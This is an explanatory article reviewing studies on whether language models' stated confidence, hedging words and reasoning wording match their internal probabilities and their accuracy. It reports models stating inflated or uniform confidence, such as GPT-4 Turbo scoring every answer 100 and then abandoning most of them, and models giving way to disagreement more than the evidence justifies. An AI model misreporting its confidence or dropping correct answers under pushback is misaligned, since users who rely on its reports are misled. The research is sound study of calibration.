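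Changing the prompt mostly moved the ratings up or down. Zhang and colleagues put a remark before the question that insulted the model, praised it, or mentioned a philosophical talk with a toaster. All three raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the internal probability. Asking the model to base its rating on its final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

The researchers conclude that stated confidence is a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to the text. Suppose a model writes 9 out of 10 whenever its internal confidence is between 40% and 95%. A reader who sees a 9 can't tell where in that range the model's confidence was. A model that uses more of the scale preserves more of the order of its confidence levels, and in the study a wider spread of ratings went with a higher correlation. But the ratings were not necessarily more accurate, because a wider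 spread also went with a larger distance between ratings and probabilities.

These are fairly small open models, several of them from 2023, and larger commercial ones may do better. The researchers also warn against treating the internal probabilities as the truth. In one task, the models had to pick out a joke misspelling of a film title or a band's name. Their ratings followed their internal probabilities unusually well, but their accuracy was relatively low. The ratings and probabilities may both have reflected how familiar the spelling looked.

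### Do hedges keep the same meaning?

A model might use "perhaps" for answers that it gives 80% of the time. Human readers would misunderstand the word, but it could still be a dependable report if the model always used it that way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 11 sets of questions with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

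They told each model to hedge its answers precisely, with at most one hedge per sentence. They then drew 20 more answers to each question and scored how much these agreed with the original sentence. A hedge's internal confidence is the average score of the sentences containing it. Sentences with no hedge formed their own category.

Liu and Cohan used the averages to predict the internal confidence of new sentences. This worked fairly well within one set of questions, where the typical error ranged from 8 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. With sentences from a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error went from 11 to 26. Difficulty is part of the reason, since for several models the same hedge went with higher internal confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate. "I think it opened in 1932" may therefore go with higher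 internal confidence in a list of famous bridges than in a list of obscure ones.

The hedges were also hard to tell apart. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the averages for different hedges varied by only about 8% of their mean. Its hedges were among the most stable in the study, but they were nearly interchangeable, so its choice of hedge gives little information.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next. But when Liu and Cohan left out the sentences with no hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. So for most of the models checked, much of the consistent information is in whether there is a hedge at all. In "It may have opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%", a reader can learn something from the presence of "may" but little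 from the choice of "may" over "probably".

When Liu and Cohan told each of four models that it had excellent awareness of its own uncertainty, the models' hedges became even less distinct.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. This reasoning is often full of doubts and corrections, so it might seem a better place to look for the model's real report than either half of the final reply. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of this reasoning with internal confidence in seven models, using five sets of hard questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

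To see what reasoning training does, they compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained further on examples of long reasoning. On graduate-level questions, Llama 3.1 8B sounded far more hesitant after this training, with its wording strength falling from 0.80 to 0.46. But its internal confidence, estimated from the network's hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. Qwen2.5 7B changed in much the same way.

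Hesitant working may still be useful in other ways. If a model writes that the bridge might date from 1931, considers a reason against that and settles on 1932, its "might" described a step in the search rather than its confidence in the final answer. Gani and colleagues score each step separately and then average, so their figures describe the whole working and are a weaker guide to how confident a reader should be in its last line.

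They estimated internal confidence from hidden states, from token probabilities, and from repeated samples of each step. These estimates disagreed about the same workings. Over whole workings, wording strength correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated samples. DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording matched its internal confidence more closely than QwQ-32B's did when confidence was estimated from hidden states or token probabilities, but slightly less closely when it was estimated from repeated samples.

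### Why internal confidence isn't a neutral judge

Token probabilities and repeated samples measure different things, and each depends on the researcher's choices. The bridge example shows how much those choices matter. Suppose that the model writes a year as a single token, and that the percentages are the usual 35% for 1932, 25% for 1931 and 20% for 1930, with 1% for each of 20 other years.

| How a researcher might measure it | Internal confidence in 1932 |
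|---|---|
| Probability of "1932" as the next piece of text | 35% |
| The same, counting only the options 1930, 1931 and 1932 | 44% |
| Share of samples with the randomness setting at 0.5 | 54% |
| Share of samples with the randomness setting at 0 | 100% |

The second figure is 35 divided by 80, because a multiple-choice question removes the other years. The third uses a temperature, or randomness setting, of 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so 1932 gets 0.1225 out of 0.227. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes its most probable year. A stated 35% would match the first figure and miss the last by 65 points, even though the model is the same.

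Written reasoning makes the difference larger. Suppose a model reasons through the evidence before answering, and 35 of 100 attempts end by favouring 1932. In each of those 35, the probability of "1932" in the final line will be close to 100%, because the reasoning before it already favours that year. Token probability then measures how well the year fits the reasoning, while repeated sampling measures how often the model's reasoning leads to that year. Pawitan and Holmes note in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) that the preceding words may justify an extremely high probability for "yes", but that it isn't obvious how to account for the probabilities of those words.

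Some estimates aren't probabilities. The token-based measure that Gani and colleagues use has no upper limit, so they divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. If they had divided by 10, most of the scores would have been lower, and wording that seemed to match a model's internal confidence might have seemed too confident.

If a model's stated confidence rises and falls with several of these measurements of internal confidence, that is good evidence that the stated number carries information about the model's state. A mismatch with one measurement is weaker evidence that the number is false, since the measurement may be wrong. Even a perfect measure of internal confidence would not show whether the year is right. *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, from MIT Jameel Clinic, describes repeated sampling as a measure of self-confidence and warns that a model can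 be confidently wrong.

### Which part predicts correct answers?

In an older comparison, token probabilities were better than the model's own statement of certainty at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four models short factual questions and told them to add "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. For ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, the added word matched whether the answer was right 53% of the time, and token probability did so 67% of the time.

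The advantage is smaller than it looks. Ni and colleagues had to choose a cutoff to turn a probability into a verdict. They fitted it on questions with known answers, and the best cutoff varied a lot between datasets. Both results are also less impressive when compared with calling every answer uncertain, which needs no information from the model. ChatGPT got only 42% of the questions right, so this rule would have been correct 58% of the time, and its stated confidence did worse than that. Llama 2 got 30% right, so the rule would have scored 70%, compared with 73% for token probability.

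More recent results don't consistently favour either the wording or the number. In the figures from Tao and colleagues on hard factual questions, GPT-5's number was a much better guide than its wording, and the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. How to correct a number also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence exceeds accuracy on average, most of all on hard tests, but falls well short of accuracy on easy ones. Subtracting a fixed 20 points from every number would therefore help on hard tests and do harm on easy ones.

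A model's wording can match its internal confidence without matching its accuracy. On a set of expert-level questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B's written reasoning had an average wording strength of 0.68, and Gani and colleagues' three estimates of its internal confidence were all between 0.65 and 0.73. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly.

A badly calibrated confidence score can still be useful for comparing answers, as long as higher confidence tends to go with better answers. A stated 90% needn't mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each classification question 16 times and took a majority vote, which was right 73% of the time. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence score raised this to 78%, and weighting by a choice among "very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain" raised it to 75%. This was a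 small test of one model, but it shows that both the words and the numbers can contain useful information.

### What happens when somebody challenges the answer?

People sometimes judge how sure a speaker is by whether she sticks to her answer. Pawitan and Holmes tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, using logic problems, questions about causes, and statistical puzzles. They asked for an answer, then wrote "Please think again carefully", whether or not the answer was right. They also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100.

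On the logic problems, GPT-4 Turbo's scores conflicted sharply with its behaviour. It gave every answer a score of 100, but when asked to think again, it changed 98% of its wrong answers and 83% of its right ones. Someone who saw only the wrong answers would have thought it very good at correcting itself.

On the questions about causes, GPT-4o's stated confidence did have some connection to whether it kept an answer. It kept 93% of the answers it had scored at 95 or more, and 77% of the others. Answers that a model kept also tended to be more accurate than ones it changed. Pawitan and Holmes also tried betting odds as a measure of confidence, but the odds had no consistent relationship to the other measures, and GPT-4o often offered even odds on answers that it then kept.

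How often a model keeps its answer depends heavily on how the person asks it to reconsider. Mistral Large 2 kept only 13% of its answers about causes after the plain request to think again. It kept 98% when the researchers first asked for a confidence score and then explained that they always ask for a double check. The explanation and the earlier score may both have contributed. If a model abandons 1932 after one request and keeps it after another, its behavior doesn't show which part of its reply was sincere.

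*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studies models that can seem both stubborn and easily swayed. The journal version reports that models change their confidence more in response to opposing advice than to supporting advice, and by more than the evidence justifies. So if a user says "I thought it was 1931" and the model gives way, this may show only that the model overreacts to disagreement.

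Letting the model decline is a gentler test, because nobody suggests that the answer is wrong. The prompt could say "Give a year only if it is more likely right than wrong". A model that then names 1932 has acted as though its confidence were above 50%, which counts against a stated 35%. The closest evidence comes from Qwen3-4B on the hidden-stamp stories. It was wrongly certain far less often when it could say "I don't know" than when it gave a score, and its willingness to decline was more consistent with its hedged sentences than with its scores.

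Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer, while token probabilities follow the evidence for the answer and whether it is correct. If he is right, "35%" is a genuine report of the model's readiness to settle on 1932, not of the chance that 1932 is right. GPT-4 Turbo's scores of 100 don't fit this account easily. But a score that never varies can't track anything, so these scores may show only that the account applies to models that use more of the scale.

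### A number written after the answer

In the two-field reply, the model writes the year before the confidence number, so the year may affect the number. Kumaran and colleagues could test for such an effect because researchers can show or hide a model's first answer when they ask for its confidence. This isn't possible with people, who remember their first answers.

When the models could see their first answer, they were more confident in it and kept it more often than they should have, even when there was evidence against it. The 2025 version of the study reports this bias in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the journal version extends the finding from simple factual questions to reasoning tasks.

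These experiments concern a model that sees an earlier answer before making a further decision. Applying them to a number in the same reply is an inference, though a natural one, since in both cases the model's own answer is part of the text it continues. If the bias does carry over, the 35% in a flat-low answer is low even though the bias raised it, so the model's confidence might be even lower if it couldn't see the year. The 95% in a hedged-high answer may be high partly because the model could see the year.

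A developer can check by opening a new session and asking "What is the chance that this bridge opened in 1932?" without mentioning that the model gave that year. Naming the year ensures that the new figure is for 1932. If the new figure is far lower than the old one, seeing its own answer probably raised the model's earlier figure.

### Two imperfect readings

Perhaps no part of the reply is the real report. On this view, the wording and the number are two imperfect readings, produced by partly different processes, and there is no further fact about which one the model means. Pawitan and Holmes come close to this view when they conclude that the models they tested lack "any internally coherent sense of confidence". Gani and colleagues suggest more cautiously that models may have no single uncertainty signal for their words to express.

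The evidence fits this view but doesn't establish it. Correlations would be weak if a model had nothing coherent to report. They would also be weak if it had a coherent state that both its words and its numbers expressed badly, or if the researchers' estimates were poor.

Neither version helps someone who has to decide what to engrave on a plaque, because she still needs to know which part to act on. But her problem is easier than the philosophical one, because she wants to know about the bridge and doesn't care whether the model is sincere. For her, the accuracy test comes first. A developer trying to find out why the two parts conflict will find the internal-confidence test more useful, and someone deciding who is to blame for a wrong plaque will care about what the prompt asked for.

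Nor does she have to choose one part and discard the other. Suppose a developer has checked 400 old replies about bridges, 100 of each kind, and found these invented results:

| Wording | Right when the number was 50% or less | Right when the number was above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Hedged | 25 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The number makes the larger difference here, but the wording also helps, since flat answers are right more often than hedged ones in both columns. The flat-low reply about 1932 should get a confidence of about 40%, and the hedged-high reply about 55%, well below its stated 95%. Reaching these figures doesn't require deciding which part of a reply was the real report. But they have to come from similar questions and the same prompt, because what hedges and numbers mean varies with the subject and the request.

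Most readers have only one reply and no record to compare it with. When a flat answer comes with a low number, the number is the better guide. Many models use flat wording by default, so it is weak evidence of confidence, while a low number is unusual in models whose scores bunch near the top. The same reasoning favors the hedge when a hedged answer comes with a high number, because high numbers are common and whether a model hedges is the most consistent feature of its wording. The hedge is reason enough to look for a dated record of the opening, but not to reject 1932. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor substitute, because it may drop a correct year as readily as a wrong one.
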